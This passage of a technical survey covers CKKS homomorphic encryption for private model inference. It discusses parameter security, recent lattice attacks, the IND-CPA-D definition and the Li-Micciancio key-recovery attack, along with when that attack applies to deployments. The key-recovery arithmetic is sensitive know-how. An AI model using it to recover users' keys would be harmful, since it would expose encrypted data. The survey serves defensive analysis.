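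The theorem covers a single run. It extends to several runs under the same keys if each new request depends only on the client's own inputs. An ordinary conversation does not meet this condition, because the user reads each answer before typing a follow-up question. The follow-up can therefore depend on the answer, which in CKKS contains noise that the reduction cannot reproduce.

### Choosing the dimension and the modulus

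The term "negligible" describes how an attacker's advantage shrinks as keys grow, but a deployed key has a fixed size. Designers therefore estimate how long the best known attack on a key of that size would take. At a security level of 128 bits, that attack takes about 2^128 operations, or roughly ten trillion years on a machine that performs 10^18 operations a second.

The estimate depends mainly on the ring dimension N, the modulus q, and the distributions of the secret and the noise. Attackers turn the RLWE samples into a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, in which an unusually short vector reveals the secret. That vector is harder to find when N is larger. Increasing q while the noise stays the same size makes it easier to find, because the vector becomes shorter relative to other vectors in the lattice.

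For a dimension of 16,384 and a ternary secret (one whose coefficients are all −1, 0 or 1), a modulus of about 438 bits gives 128-bit security against ordinary computers. This figure comes from the Homomorphic Encryption Standard, which researchers from universities and companies published in 2018. If each multiplication uses 40 bits, this modulus allows at most ten multiplications in a row, which is enough for a small classifier but far too few for a language model.

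Kanpak and Unat use a dimension of 65,536 and a modulus of 1,465 bits:

| Part of the modulus | Bits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary computation | 649 |
| Bootstrapping | 714 |
| Extra primes for the evaluation keys | 102 |
| Total | 1,465 |

Bootstrapping takes almost half of the total, and its share alone would exceed the 438 bits available at dimension 16,384. The 102 bits in the last row also count toward the total. No data ciphertext uses them, but the evaluation keys are encryptions under the same secret and use the whole modulus. An attacker can attack whichever published samples are easiest, so an estimate based only on the data ciphertexts would overstate the security.

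The permitted bit length of the modulus grows roughly in proportion to the dimension. A limit of 438 bits at dimension 16,384 scales to about 1,750 bits at 65,536, so this system's 1,465 bits looks conservative. But its secret is sparse (most coefficients are zero) as well as ternary, and some of the apparent margin has to make up for that. Kanpak and Unat report 128 bits of classical security, meaning security against attackers without a quantum computer, using the lattice estimator, a program that estimates how much computation known attacks need. The calculation doesn't account for the evaluation keys' dependence on the secret, so the 128-bit figure also assumes circular security.

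### Ternary and sparse secrets

RLWE has unusually strong theoretical support for a cryptographic assumption. This support comes from its connection to ideal lattices, which have the same ring structure. For suitable parameters, an efficient method of solving random RLWE instances would also give an efficient method of finding approximately shortest vectors in every ideal lattice, including the hardest ones. Cryptographers call this a worst-case guarantee.

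The parameters used in practice fall outside what the theory supports. Li and Micciancio explain that it supports noise with a standard deviation on the order of √N, and a secret that is either uniformly random or drawn from the same distribution as the noise. When the dimension N is 65,536, √N is 256, but the 2018 standard assumes a standard deviation of about 3.2. Implementers also choose binary and ternary secrets, which are narrower than the theory allows, because small secrets keep the noise from growing quickly. Li and Micciancio note that these distributions lack the same justification, although they knew of no efficient attack on them.

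Sparse secrets depart further from the theory. They reduce the computation needed for CKKS bootstrapping, because the polynomial the server evaluates depends on the number of non-zero coefficients in the secret. They also make the secret's coefficients easier to guess. If 192 of 65,536 coefficients are non-zero, a guess that a particular coefficient is zero will be right 99.7 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time for an ordinary ternary secret. Attacks that combine such guesses with lattice methods can therefore work on a smaller problem.

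The 2018 standard has tables for ternary secrets but none for sparse ones, so a designer who uses a sparse secret cannot look up a safe modulus there. An estimate of 128-bit security for a sparse secret can still be sound, but it depends more heavily on whether the estimator includes the best current attack.

### Attacks on RLWE as of late 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic released an AI-discovered quantum algorithm that attacks some versions of RLWE. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, or CIRG, a group of cryptographers whom the company briefed two weeks earlier, published an evaluation on the day of the announcement. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the running time is roughly

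n^(poly(k)·log n)

where n is the degree of the ring, which for CKKS is the dimension N, and k is the rank, the number of ring elements that make up each lattice vector. For a fixed rank this is quasi-polynomial, which means that it grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential.

Before the paper was out, the quantum-computing theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that RLWE and its generalisation Module-LWE "can no longer be considered quantumly hard", although the algorithm was too slow to run in practice. After the paper appeared, he added a qualification, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, that the running time is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank. The effect on actual encryption could therefore depend strongly on whether somebody improves the dependence on rank.

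CIRG estimate that the attack currently needs far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the smallest parameter sets of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main lattice standards of the US standards agency NIST. Older attacks need far fewer operations but are still far out of reach. Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits advises users of those standards to do nothing for now. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithm has an advantage only when the ring has an extremely large degree, whereas NIST's schemes use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024.

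CKKS is more exposed to this line of research than NIST's standards are. It uses the same type of ring as ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but those schemes become stronger by increasing the rank while the degree stays at 256. CKKS keeps the rank small and increases the degree, to between 16,384 and 65,536. The new algorithm gains on older attacks as the degree increases. It also needs much more computation at higher ranks, which might protect other schemes but does little for CKKS.

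Ignoring constants, n^(log₂ n) is 2^64 for a degree n of 256 and 2^256 for a degree of 65,536, so the exponent grows only fourfold when the degree grows 256-fold. If the attack were exponential in the degree, the exponent would also grow 256-fold. These figures are not estimates of the attack's running time, because the omitted constants are enormous. It is also unclear whether the algorithm applies to typical CKKS parameters at all. Ryan points out that the modulus and the size of the noise strongly influence whether such an attack succeeds, and a CKKS modulus of 1,465 bits is far larger than ML-KEM's 12-bit modulus.

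The estimators behind the parameter tables treat an RLWE problem as an unstructured problem of the same size, because the most practical lattice attacks ignore the ring structure. The new algorithm weakens the case for doing this because it exploits that structure, at least for quantum computers and very large degrees. CIRG report that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice cryptosystem. The result therefore does not change estimates of classical security, such as Kanpak and Unat's 128 bits, but it does weaken the support for claims that CKKS will also resist quantum computers.

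In a footnote, CIRG also mention separate, slightly subexponential classical attacks on structured lattices. These build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. "Slightly subexponential" describes how the running time grows, not what it is at any particular size. Of all the recent results, this one could bear most directly on classical estimates for CKKS, since it needs no quantum computer and CKKS dimensions are large. Researchers would first have to work out at what sizes, if any, these attacks become faster than the ones that estimators already include.

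A July 2026 attack on HAWK, a candidate for a new signature standard, matters less here. Recovering a HAWK key means finding a hidden transformation between two lattices (The Hacker News, 2026), and CKKS does not rely on that problem.

### The December 2026 statement on cryptographic weaknesses

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods, but said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, pose no immediate threat to the public and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers.

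This is mildly reassuring for CKKS. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on Module-LWE over the same family of rings as CKKS, so a general method for solving structured lattice problems would probably have weakened them too. The companies also say the new standards use different mathematics from the algorithms in which they found weaknesses. If those algorithms secure ordinary internet connections, an eavesdropper who broke a client's connection to an inference server would still find only CKKS ciphertexts.

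Anthropic and OpenAI vouched for NIST's standards, including ML-KEM, but that is not evidence that any particular CKKS parameters are safe. A scheme can share a family of assumptions with ML-KEM and still fail because of a feature that NIST's standards lack, such as a modulus of more than a thousand bits, a sparse secret or published encryptions of s².

The statement gives designers no reason to change N or q, but the lattice papers give some reason for caution when data must stay secret for decades, as medical records often must. A server can keep a copy of every ciphertext it receives, and replacing the keys later will not protect those copies. The usual remedy, a larger ring dimension, would add less protection against the new quantum algorithm than against older attacks. Changing to BFV, BGV or TFHE would not remove the dependence on lattices. CIRG encourage designers to combine schemes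 that rest on different mathematics. This is practical when two computers are only agreeing on a key, but there is no comparable second scheme to combine with CKKS when a server has to compute on the ciphertexts.

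## The view that observed decryptions must be part of the threat model

In October 2020, the cryptographers Li and Micciancio warned the developers of the main CKKS libraries that a passive observer could recover a user's secret key from a ciphertext and its decrypted values, without solving RLWE. They published the attack at Eurocrypt 2021, together with a stronger security definition, IND-CPA-D, which CKKS does not meet.

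Proponents of this view do not dispute the proof that CKKS is IND-CPA secure. They object that an approximate scheme "can satisfy IND-CPA security and still be completely insecure", because some real attackers see decrypted results, while the attacker in the IND-CPA game never does.

Their passive attacker may know both the messages and the computation, and may also see the final result if the owner publishes or shares it.

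The usual security proof for encrypted inference applies only if the server never learns a decrypted result. IND-CPA-D is meant to hold even when an attacker sees the decrypted result.

### The IND-CPA-D game

The "D" stands for decryption oracles. An oracle is a service that the attacker can call on without seeing how it works inside.

As in the IND-CPA game, the challenger generates the keys, gives the attacker everything except the secret key, and secretly fixes a bit b as 0 or 1. It also keeps a record, in which each row holds two messages and one ciphertext. The attacker can then make three kinds of query, in any order:

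- In an encryption query, the attacker submits two messages, m₀ and m₁. The challenger encrypts m_b, adds the row (m₀, m₁, c) to the record and returns the ciphertext c.
- In an evaluation query, the attacker names a function and some rows. The challenger applies the function to the ciphertexts in those rows. It also applies it, unencrypted, to the first messages and to the second messages. It enters all three results as a new row and returns the new ciphertext.
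- In a decryption query, the attacker names a row. If the two messages in that row are equal, the challenger decrypts the ciphertext and returns the result. Otherwise it refuses.

At the end, the attacker guesses b. Its advantage is defined as in the IND-CPA game, and a scheme is IND-CPA-D secure if every efficient attacker has negligible advantage.

In a short run of the game, the attacker might first submit the pair (1, 3) and then the pair (4, 2). It then asks the challenger to add the two encrypted numbers. The record now has three rows:

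| Row | Message if b = 0 | Message if b = 1 | Ciphertext | If the attacker asks for a decryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | c₁ | Refused |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | c₂ | Refused |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | c₃ | Permitted |

Decrypting row 1 would return 1 or 3 and reveal b. No encryption scheme could be secure if that query were allowed, so the challenger refuses it. The challenger allows the query for row 3 because the sum is 5 whichever messages it encrypted. An exact scheme returns 5 for that row, but CKKS might return 5.002.

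The challenger has to return the actual decryption of c₃, noise included, rather than copy the 5 from its record. Brzuska, Canard and colleagues stress this point in *Relations Among New CCA Security Notions for Approximate FHE*. For an exact scheme the two answers are the same, but with CKKS the noise is the only part of the answer the attacker did not already know.

In encrypted inference, the two messages could be two versions of a clinician's note, only one of which mentions diabetes. If the model predicts the same length of hospital stay for both, the attacker may see the prediction but must still be unable to tell which note the client encrypted. If the predictions differ, anyone who sees the prediction can tell the notes apart, and encryption cannot prevent that.

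The attacker may also submit the same message twice. The resulting row gives no direct clue to b, but it represents data the attacker already knows, perhaps because the attacker supplied it. The challenger will always decrypt such a row.

### What the attacker cannot submit

A decryption query contains a row number, not a ciphertext. The attacker can make its own ciphertexts with the public key and modify those it has received, but it cannot have the results decrypted. The challenger produces every ciphertext in the record using the proper encryption and evaluation algorithms.

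This separates IND-CPA-D from security against chosen-ciphertext attacks, in which the attacker submits ciphertexts that it has made or altered. No homomorphic scheme can achieve the strongest form of that security, because an attacker could add 1 to the challenge ciphertext, ask for the decryption of the sum and subtract 1 from the answer. In the IND-CPA-D game, the same addition creates a row with the messages x₀ + 1 and x₁ + 1, and the challenger refuses to decrypt it because the two messages differ.

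An artificial example from Brzuska and colleagues shows the limit of the definition. A designer takes a secure scheme, publishes a random ciphertext, and changes decryption so that it returns the secret key for that ciphertext. The altered scheme is still IND-CPA-D secure, because the attacker has no realistic way to get that ciphertext into the record. But anyone who could send it directly to the client for decryption and see the result would have the key.

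IND-CPA-D does not guarantee circuit privacy. The function in an evaluation query doesn't depend on the challenge bit b, so the game doesn't test whether a ciphertext hides the function.

Researchers now use the definition well beyond the original attack. In *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games*, Lee, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) wrote the game as a program in Rocq, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a proof). *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) adapts the definition to encrypted averaging, where the evaluation oracle only has to perform addition.

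### Why the two definitions agree for a perfectly correct scheme

Li and Micciancio prove that an exact scheme is IND-CPA secure if and only if it is IND-CPA-D secure, so seeing decrypted results does not help an attacker against such a scheme.

IND-CPA-D security implies IND-CPA security, because an IND-CPA-D attacker can play the IND-CPA game by making a single encryption query and ignoring the other oracles.

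For the other direction, suppose an attacker A wins the IND-CPA-D game against an exact scheme. Another attacker, B, can then win the IND-CPA game by playing the challenger's part for A. B has the public key and the evaluation keys, so it can encrypt messages, evaluate functions and keep the record. When A asks for a permitted decryption, B looks up the row, where the two messages agree, and returns that message. B never needs the secret key, and A cannot notice the substitution because real decryption would have given the same answer.

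A may submit many pairs of messages, while B receives only one challenge ciphertext in its own game. The proof therefore switches from the first messages to the second ones a query at a time, much as Kanpak and Unat replace the ciphertexts of a prompt. If A makes at most ℓ encryption and evaluation queries, then

Adv_D(A) ≤ Adv(B₀) + Adv(B₁) + … + Adv(B_(ℓ−1)) + negl

Here Adv_D is the advantage in the IND-CPA-D game, Adv is the advantage in the IND-CPA game, and each B uses its challenge ciphertext at a different point in A's sequence of queries. The last term is negligible and accounts for the chance of incorrect decryption. If the scheme is IND-CPA secure, every term on the right is negligible, so A's advantage is too.

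Stehlé (2024) points out in *Attacks Against the CPA-D Security of Exact FHE Schemes* that the lemma requires perfect correctness or an extremely small probability of error, and that software for exact schemes does not always meet this requirement.

For CKKS, the argument fails when B answers a decryption query. B's record contains 5, but the real challenger would return 5.002, so A could immediately tell the difference. To imitate the challenger, B would have to produce the right noise, which depends on the secret key and the encryption randomness. A failed proof does not by itself give A an attack, but in CKKS the noise is enough to recover the secret key.

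### What a CKKS decryption reveals

From here on, b is again the second half of a ciphertext and not the hidden bit. Someone who has both a CKKS ciphertext (a, b) and its decrypted value, m + e, can rearrange the decryption formula to give

a·s = (m + e) − b (mod q)

Apart from sign convention, this is the linear relation that Li and Micciancio published. Its only unknown is the secret key s, and no noise remains to protect the key. In the toy example from the first section, the observer sees 1253 and 80,089,771. Subtracting the second from the first modulo 100,000,000 gives 19,911,482, which is exactly the product a·s that masked the message.

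With an exact scheme, the observer learns the message m but not the noise e, because decryption rounds e away. If the scheme multiplies messages by B before encrypting them, the observer can compute B·m − b = a·s − e, but this is still an RLWE sample whose noise protects s.

The CKKS relation contains m + e only as a single quantity, so the observer does not need to know the true answer to recover the key. The attacker in the IND-CPA-D game may know all the inputs and the function, but key recovery requires only a ciphertext and its decryption.

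The relation holds whatever function is computed, because relinearisation brings the result of a multiplication back to a ciphertext with two parts. It applies to the output of a logistic regression as much as to a freshly encrypted number. HEAAN, the first CKKS implementation, used a power-of-two modulus, for which an observer may need several decrypted results to recover the key. Most later libraries use a modulus that is a prime or a product of distinct primes, for which one result is enough with high probability.

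An attacker who has the key can read everything the client encrypted under it, including data unrelated to the published result. Even so, Li and Micciancio recommend that designers aim for IND-CPA-D security and not only protection against key recovery. A modified scheme might prevent key recovery and still let an attacker tell which of two messages was encrypted.

The relation is exact only if the observer has the exact polynomial m + e. A library normally converts this polynomial into up to N/2 floating-point numbers before showing the result to its user, so the observer has to convert them back. This recovers every coefficient correctly if the rounding errors in the two conversions stay below one half. Experiments were needed to determine whether they do.

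### Experiments on HEAAN, PALISADE, SEAL and HElib

Li and Micciancio tested their attack on four open-source libraries: HEAAN, PALISADE, Microsoft's SEAL and IBM's HElib. They set the ring dimension to 65,536, the largest that the libraries supported, and the modulus to about 350 bits. By the usual estimates, these settings give well over 256 bits of security against attacks on RLWE, so a successful key recovery could not be due to weak parameters.

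Each run generated a key, encrypted random numbers in all 32,768 slots of a ciphertext, computed a function on them and decrypted the result. The program then tried to recover the key from the final ciphertext and the decrypted numbers. The runs used three functions that are common in machine learning on encrypted data. The variance takes a squaring, several rotations and additions, and a multiplication by a constant. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), and the exponential function were each approximated by polynomials of degree 5 and degree 10.

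The tests varied the input size and the scaling factor, the latter between 2^30 and 2^50. Each setting had 100 runs per library. The table gives the number of settings in which every run recovered the key.

| Function | Library | Settings with recovery in every run |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | All four | 26 of 30 |
| Logistic and exponential | HEAAN | 22 of 24 |
| Logistic and exponential | PALISADE | 22 of 24 |
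| Logistic and exponential | SEAL | 22 of 24 |
| Logistic and exponential | HElib | 4 of 12 |

A run took from several seconds to a minute on a desktop processor. Most of that time went into generating keys and computing on the ciphertexts, and recovering the key was quick.

The failures occurred with large plaintexts, when the norm of the polynomial's coefficient vector exceeded 2^52. Double-precision numbers have 53 significant bits, so beyond that size the conversions lose the final digits that the relation depends on. In the variance tests, this happened only with a scaling factor of 2^50 and inputs of magnitude 64 or more. HElib had more failures because it adjusts its scaling factors itself and tends to make them larger.

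More accurate software was slightly easier to attack. PALISADE decoded its results with 64 bits of precision, which helped the attack slightly. RNS-HEAAN, a variant of HEAAN that the two researchers tested less extensively, lost a few bits in a conversion between number formats, and the attack failed more often. The success rate rose when they converted the numbers more carefully.

They argue that the settings with failed runs are insecure too, because a lattice method could correct the rounding errors in polynomial time. They did not run this method, since existing lattice-reduction software could not handle such a large dimension. Their theorem does not cover those settings, because it requires an error of at most about q√N / 2^(N/2), which is far below 1 for a dimension of 65,536 and a 350-bit modulus. The average errors they report there range from 1.2 to 80. Treating these settings as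 insecure is still sensible, because the digits are lost to floating-point rounding, which a more precise library could avoid.

The same program acted as both client and attacker, so the tests confirm the arithmetic but do not show how an outsider would obtain the decrypted numbers. They also gave the attacker every slot at the library's full precision, whereas an observer who learns only a predicted word or a diagnosis has much less information. None of the tests ran a complete neural network, but this matters less because deeper computations had no significant effect on the attack, as expected from a relation that does not depend on the function being computed.

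The developers of all four libraries quickly acknowledged that the attack worked. Some warned users to keep decrypted results private, and others changed the decryption function. Li and Micciancio confirmed that their attack no longer worked against the development versions of HElib and PALISADE. According to OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure*, the PALISADE team released its protected version before the attack became public. *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy*, a later paper by Li, Micciancio and colleagues, presents a general way to strengthen approximate schemes, with some loss of precision.

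### Limits on the number and order of queries

Some applications can restrict what an attacker sees. A service might change its key after a fixed number of decrypted results, or collect and encrypt all its data before it releases anything. Li and Micciancio define weaker versions of IND-CPA-D for such cases. These versions are all equivalent for exact schemes, but an approximate scheme can meet one and fail another.

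In (q, ℓ)-IND-CPA-D, the attacker may make at most q decryption queries and at most ℓ encryption and evaluation queries (q here is not the modulus). Ordinary IND-CPA is the case with q = 0 and ℓ = 1. If only the decryption queries have a fixed limit, the property is called q-IND-CPA-D.

For any fixed q of at least 2, there is an approximate scheme that is secure against q decryption queries but not against q + 1. To build one, a designer takes an exact scheme and splits its secret key into q + 1 shares. Any q of the shares look random, but all of them together give the key. Decryption then adds one share to each result, encoded as a small error, and the message determines which share it adds. For q = 2, the shares could be r₁, r₂ and sk ⊕ r₁ ⊕ r₂, where sk is the secret key, r₁ and r₂ look random, and ⊕ is bitwise XOR, so XORing all three shares gives sk. Two decryptions give the attacker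 at most two shares, which are useless on their own, but a third decryption can give the attacker the remaining share and therefore the key.

Although nobody would deploy this scheme, it proves that security for a thousand decryptions does not, in general, imply security for one more. A designer who relies on a limit has to enforce it. Lee and colleagues include the limit in their version of the security game, which aborts when the attacker exceeds it.

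The timing of queries can matter as much as their number. A non-adaptive attacker sees the public keys and must then state all its queries before it receives any answers, whereas an adaptive attacker can see each answer before choosing the next query. A statistical study with a fixed plan is close to the non-adaptive case, while a conversation with a language model is adaptive.

Another artificial scheme separates these two cases. Its decryption adds an error computed with a secret scrambling function F that is its own inverse, so F(F(x)) = x. If the attacker asks for the decryption of an encrypted 0, the error is F(sk), which looks random. The attacker then submits F(sk) as its next message. When the challenger decrypts it, the error is F(F(sk)), which is the key. An attacker who had to choose both messages in advance would not have known F(sk) in time to submit it.

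Li and Micciancio left open whether security against ℓ encryption and evaluation queries implies security against ℓ + 1. In 2025 Brzuska and colleagues showed that it does not, when ℓ counts the pairs of different messages that the attacker submits. One of their examples is a scheme for addition whose decryption has an ordinary error of at most 1. Encryption adds a further error of 0 to the message 0, 2 to the message 10,000 and 8 to the message 20,000. The attacker submits the pairs (10,000, 0) and (10,000, 20,000) and asks for their sum. Both sums are 20,000, so the challenger agrees to decrypt. The result is about 20,004 if the challenger encrypted the first message of each pair and about 20,008 if it encrypted the second, and the ordinary error is too small to hide the difference. If the attacker submitted only one pair of different messages, the two sums would differ whenever they included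 that pair, and the challenger would refuse to decrypt.

For an exact scheme, security for one encrypted message implies security for many. This implication can fail for an approximate scheme, so a proof that considers only one message the attacker is uncertain about may miss attacks that combine several.

None of these restrictions makes unmodified CKKS secure. When the modulus is a product of distinct primes, an attacker can recover the key with one encryption query and one decryption query, both chosen in advance. Changing keys after every result would limit the damage to the data under one key, but the client would have to generate and send a new set of large evaluation keys each time. The restricted definitions are more useful for modified versions of CKKS, where the protection a designer adds can depend on how many results the service will release.

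### Hospital data and other settings at risk

Li and Micciancio give the example of a medical data service. Several hospitals encrypt their patients' records under a common public key and upload them to a cloud provider. An investigator, perhaps from one of the hospitals, asks for a statistic, and the cloud provider computes it on the encrypted records. The service then decrypts the result, possibly with the help of a third party that holds the secret key, and sends it to the investigator.

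This attack would still work if the service checked that each request is legitimate and that the statistic does not identify any patient. An average over thousands of patients can pass both checks while the noise in its last digits reveals the key. Since all the hospitals encrypted their records under that key, a single result could expose the entire database.

The investigator would also need a ciphertext, because someone who receives only the average does not know a or b and cannot write down the relation. One party could have both if an investigator downloaded the encrypted result, or if an employee of the cloud provider read the statistic in a published article. The two researchers also mention networks of connected vehicles, in which a passive attacker could have access to the ciphertexts and the decrypted analyses.

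OpenFHE describes a case closer to machine learning. Several companies send data encrypted under a common key to a server, which trains a model on all of it and returns the decrypted model to them. One of the companies might use the model to recover the secret key and read the others' data. OpenFHE concludes that IND-CPA is not enough for CKKS whenever the data owners publish decrypted results or share them with anyone they do not completely trust. It describes these as special applications, whereas most earlier uses of homomorphic encryption had relied on IND-CPA.

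Some recent systems, by design, let the same parties see both ciphertexts and decrypted answers. *HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026) describes organisations that jointly fine-tune a classifier under CKKS, with the secret key split among them. Its semi-honest adversary controls the server and a group of clients too small to decrypt alone, and these parties pool everything they see. The server has the ciphertexts, and each client learns the predicted labels for its own queries, up to a fixed limit. A security argument for such a system has to account for both the ciphertexts and the labels.

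Narasimhan makes the same distinction for statistical software. His demonstrations use the default CKKS mode of the OpenFHE library, and he claims no IND-CPA-D security for them. He advises adding protective noise, chosen for the exact computation and number of queries, when releasing decrypted results to a party that also sees the corresponding ciphertexts.

Whether the attack works is a separate question from how many deployments fit that description. Cheon, Hong and Kim (2020) addressed the latter in *Remark on the Security of CKKS Scheme in Practice*, the same year the attack became public.

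## The view that the attack is out of scope when only the client decrypts

Li and Micciancio's attacker needs both a ciphertext and its decrypted value to recover a CKKS key. In ordinary encrypted inference, the server has the ciphertexts, but only the client has the decrypted values. Many designers therefore conclude that the attack is outside their threat model and that IND-CPA security is enough.

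In December 2020, Jung Hee Cheon, one of the inventors of CKKS, and two co-authors discussed which applications the attack applies to. They described an attacker who can ask for decryptions of valid ciphertexts. Their paper also introduced an extension of the HEaaN library and examined how HElib, PALISADE, Lattigo and SEAL mitigated the attack.

### The premises of the argument

The argument has three premises:

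- Only the client holds the secret key.
- No decrypted value, and nothing computed from its noise, reaches a party that has the ciphertexts.
- The server follows the protocol.

If all three are true, the server sees only public keys and ciphertexts, like the attacker in the IND-CPA game. It has no access to the decryption oracle that the IND-CPA-D game provides. Without decryption queries, an IND-CPA-D attacker is no more powerful than an IND-CPA attacker, so IND-CPA security suffices.

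This reasoning is consistent with Li and Micciancio's results, since they accept that CKKS is IND-CPA secure. The disagreement is about how many real systems satisfy the argument's premises, and for how long.

The premise about decrypted values is the hardest to satisfy because it covers the client's visible behavior as well as any results it sends to the server. A client might repeat a query because the answer looked wrong, or end a session because the model had finished its reply. The server sees both actions, and both depend on decrypted values.

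When there is only one exchange, the server's honesty matters little for secrecy, because the client sends its keys and encrypted input before the server does anything and sends nothing afterwards. A dishonest server could return a worthless answer, and Kanpak and Unat point out that the client could not detect this, but the server would still have only the ciphertexts it started with. Its honesty matters more once the client reacts to what it has decrypted, because a dishonest server can choose what the client decrypts.

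### Papers and libraries that draw this boundary

Kanpak and Unat rely on this argument for their language-model system. They conclude that the key-recovery attack "does not apply" because their client never reveals anything it decrypts to the server. According to their appendix, even a retry or a published token falls outside the theorem if it depends on a decrypted value.

In *Exploring CKKS Parameter Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning*, Saengtong, Sinthong and Rattanavipanon (2026) make the same argument for federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. The server in their system, pFedCKKS, combines encrypted model updates and never has access to decryption, so they call IND-CPA-D "not applicable in our setting".

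Narasimhan is more cautious. He draws the same boundary as the others but does not say that his own demonstrations fall on the safe side of it.

The library developers responded to the attack by warning users and by changing the decryption function. A warning leaves each application's developer responsible for making sure the premises hold, while a changed decryption function can also protect people who never read the warning. According to OpenFHE, the PALISADE team added Gaussian noise to decryption in version 1.10.6, and several other libraries now offer an extended version of CKKS.

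That protection is not automatic in OpenFHE 1.5.1, the version Narasimhan used. To get the library's experimental protection, a developer has to select a noise-flooding mode, run a separate pass to estimate the noise, and generate a fresh key pair. A developer who skips these steps cannot claim IND-CPA-D security and needs the premises to be true.

Whether they are true depends on the deployment:

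| Deployment | Who has the ciphertexts | Who sees decrypted values | Does the exclusion hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-query classification | Server | Client | Yes, if the client keeps the raw output |
| Text generation in which the client picks each token | Server | Client | It blocks the published attack, but the proof has a gap |
| Hybrid with multi-party computation | Server | Client, with masks on intermediate values | Yes, if the multi-party steps are secure |
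| Federated learning with one shared key | Server | Every participant | Only if no participant colludes and the server never gets the model |
| Threshold decryption in HE-OFT | Server and any clients that collude with it | The client that asked | No |
| Joint statistics with threshold keys | Aggregator and sites | Aggregator and, for some results, sites | No |
| Client that passes on raw output | Server | Client and every recipient | Not once the output reaches someone with the ciphertexts |

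### A single query

Narasimhan describes a hospital that sends encrypted biomarkers to a diagnostic laboratory. The laboratory applies its own risk model and returns an encrypted score, which only the hospital can decrypt. If the hospital sends nothing back, the attack is out of scope for the patient's data. It is also out of scope for an image classifier that answers one query.

The hospital will presumably act on the score, and the laboratory might learn what it did, for example that it admitted the patient. That decision depends on a decrypted value, but the noise could change it only if the score were almost exactly at the admission threshold. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the noise never exceeds one billionth, the noise can change at most about two decisions in a billion. The laboratory therefore almost certainly learns nothing about the key, although it does learn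 something about the patient.

### Text generation with the client in the loop

When the client picks each token, the server receives a freshly encrypted embedding and never sees the scores, so it lacks the decrypted value that the published attack requires.

The IND-CPA proof still has a gap because the client picks each token from noisy scores, and reproducing that noise in the proof requires the secret key. Kanpak and Unat's theorem does not cover follow-up questions in a conversation for the same reason.

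The gap would not matter if the noise almost never changed the token, because anyone who knew the prompt and the weights could then work out the token without the key. There are too few measurements to show this. In Kanpak and Unat's tests on nanoGPT, where the server picked the tokens under encryption, the output matched the plaintext model on 24 of 24 tokens for one prompt, 16 of 16 for another, and only 5 of 8 for a third.

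A designer could instead assume that CKKS remains secure when it encrypts messages that depend on the key in this way. Designers already make a similar assumption about the evaluation keys. The assumption would be reasonable here too, but it goes beyond IND-CPA, so a paper that cites only IND-CPA has not stated it.

### Masked values in hybrid protocols

In EncFormer, the hybrid system of Zhu and colleagues, the client decrypts many values during a single query. For BERT-base, a 12-layer language model, the server sends the client 48 ciphertexts per layer, or 576 in all.

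Before sending each ciphertext, the server adds a random polynomial whose coefficients can take any value the modulus allows. In the toy example with a modulus of 100,000,000, the client would decrypt 1253 plus a random number between 0 and 99,999,999, so it would learn nothing about 1253 from the result. The client keeps the result as its share, and the server keeps the negative of the random number as its own. The two shares add up to the message and its noise, but neither party sees the sum. The parties then compute on their shares, and the client encrypts its new share before returning it.

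The exclusion holds because no decrypted value reaches the server in readable form, but this depends on the multi-party steps. The server knows its own mask, so if a flaw in those steps revealed the client's share, the server could subtract the mask and obtain the decrypted value, including its noise. Because the server already has the matching ciphertext, a flaw that seemed to expose one intermediate value could endanger the key and everything the client had encrypted under it.

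The protocol for the genomic model described earlier has no such masks. The server still sees only ciphertexts, but the proof has the same gap as in token-by-token generation.

### Federated learning with a shared key

In pFedCKKS, a leader generates one secret key and gives it to every participating organisation. In each round, the server sends the organisations the encrypted global model. They decrypt it, train it on their own data, and return encrypted updates, which the server averages. Saengtong and colleagues assume that the server is honest-but-curious, that the organisations are honest and do not collude with it, and that secure connections prevent anyone from intercepting another participant's ciphertexts.

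If these assumptions hold, the server never sees a decrypted model. But each update comes from training on a model that contains decryption noise, and Saengtong and colleagues' proof covers only one uploaded update, not how later updates depend on earlier decryptions. This gap is harder to dismiss than in text generation, because a little noise in the scores usually leaves the token unchanged, while noise in the model nearly always changes the trained parameters slightly. Since the updates are encrypted, this is again a missing step in the proof and not a known attack.

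The more practical risk is that the server obtains the model. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* describes a protocol of this kind in which the clients can send the decrypted result to the aggregator as an optional last step. IND-CPA security is enough without that step if the channels are private and there is no collusion, but the paper turns to IND-CPA-D when the step is included. Sending the result at the end of training can therefore bring the attack into scope, even though it was out of scope in every earlier round.

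Such a message is quite likely, because the server's operator may want to use the model it helped to train. An organisation might also publish the model. Either would expose a lot of data. One of the handwriting classifiers that Saengtong and colleagues train has 6.6 million parameters, which fill about 1,600 ciphertexts of 4,096 numbers each. With the kind of modulus most libraries use, a single ciphertext and its exact decrypted value are usually enough to recover the key.

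### Collusion and split keys

A participant in pFedCKKS who wanted to help the server would not need the CKKS attack, because the participant could give it the secret key. IND-CPA security would then fail too, so a stronger security definition would not help.

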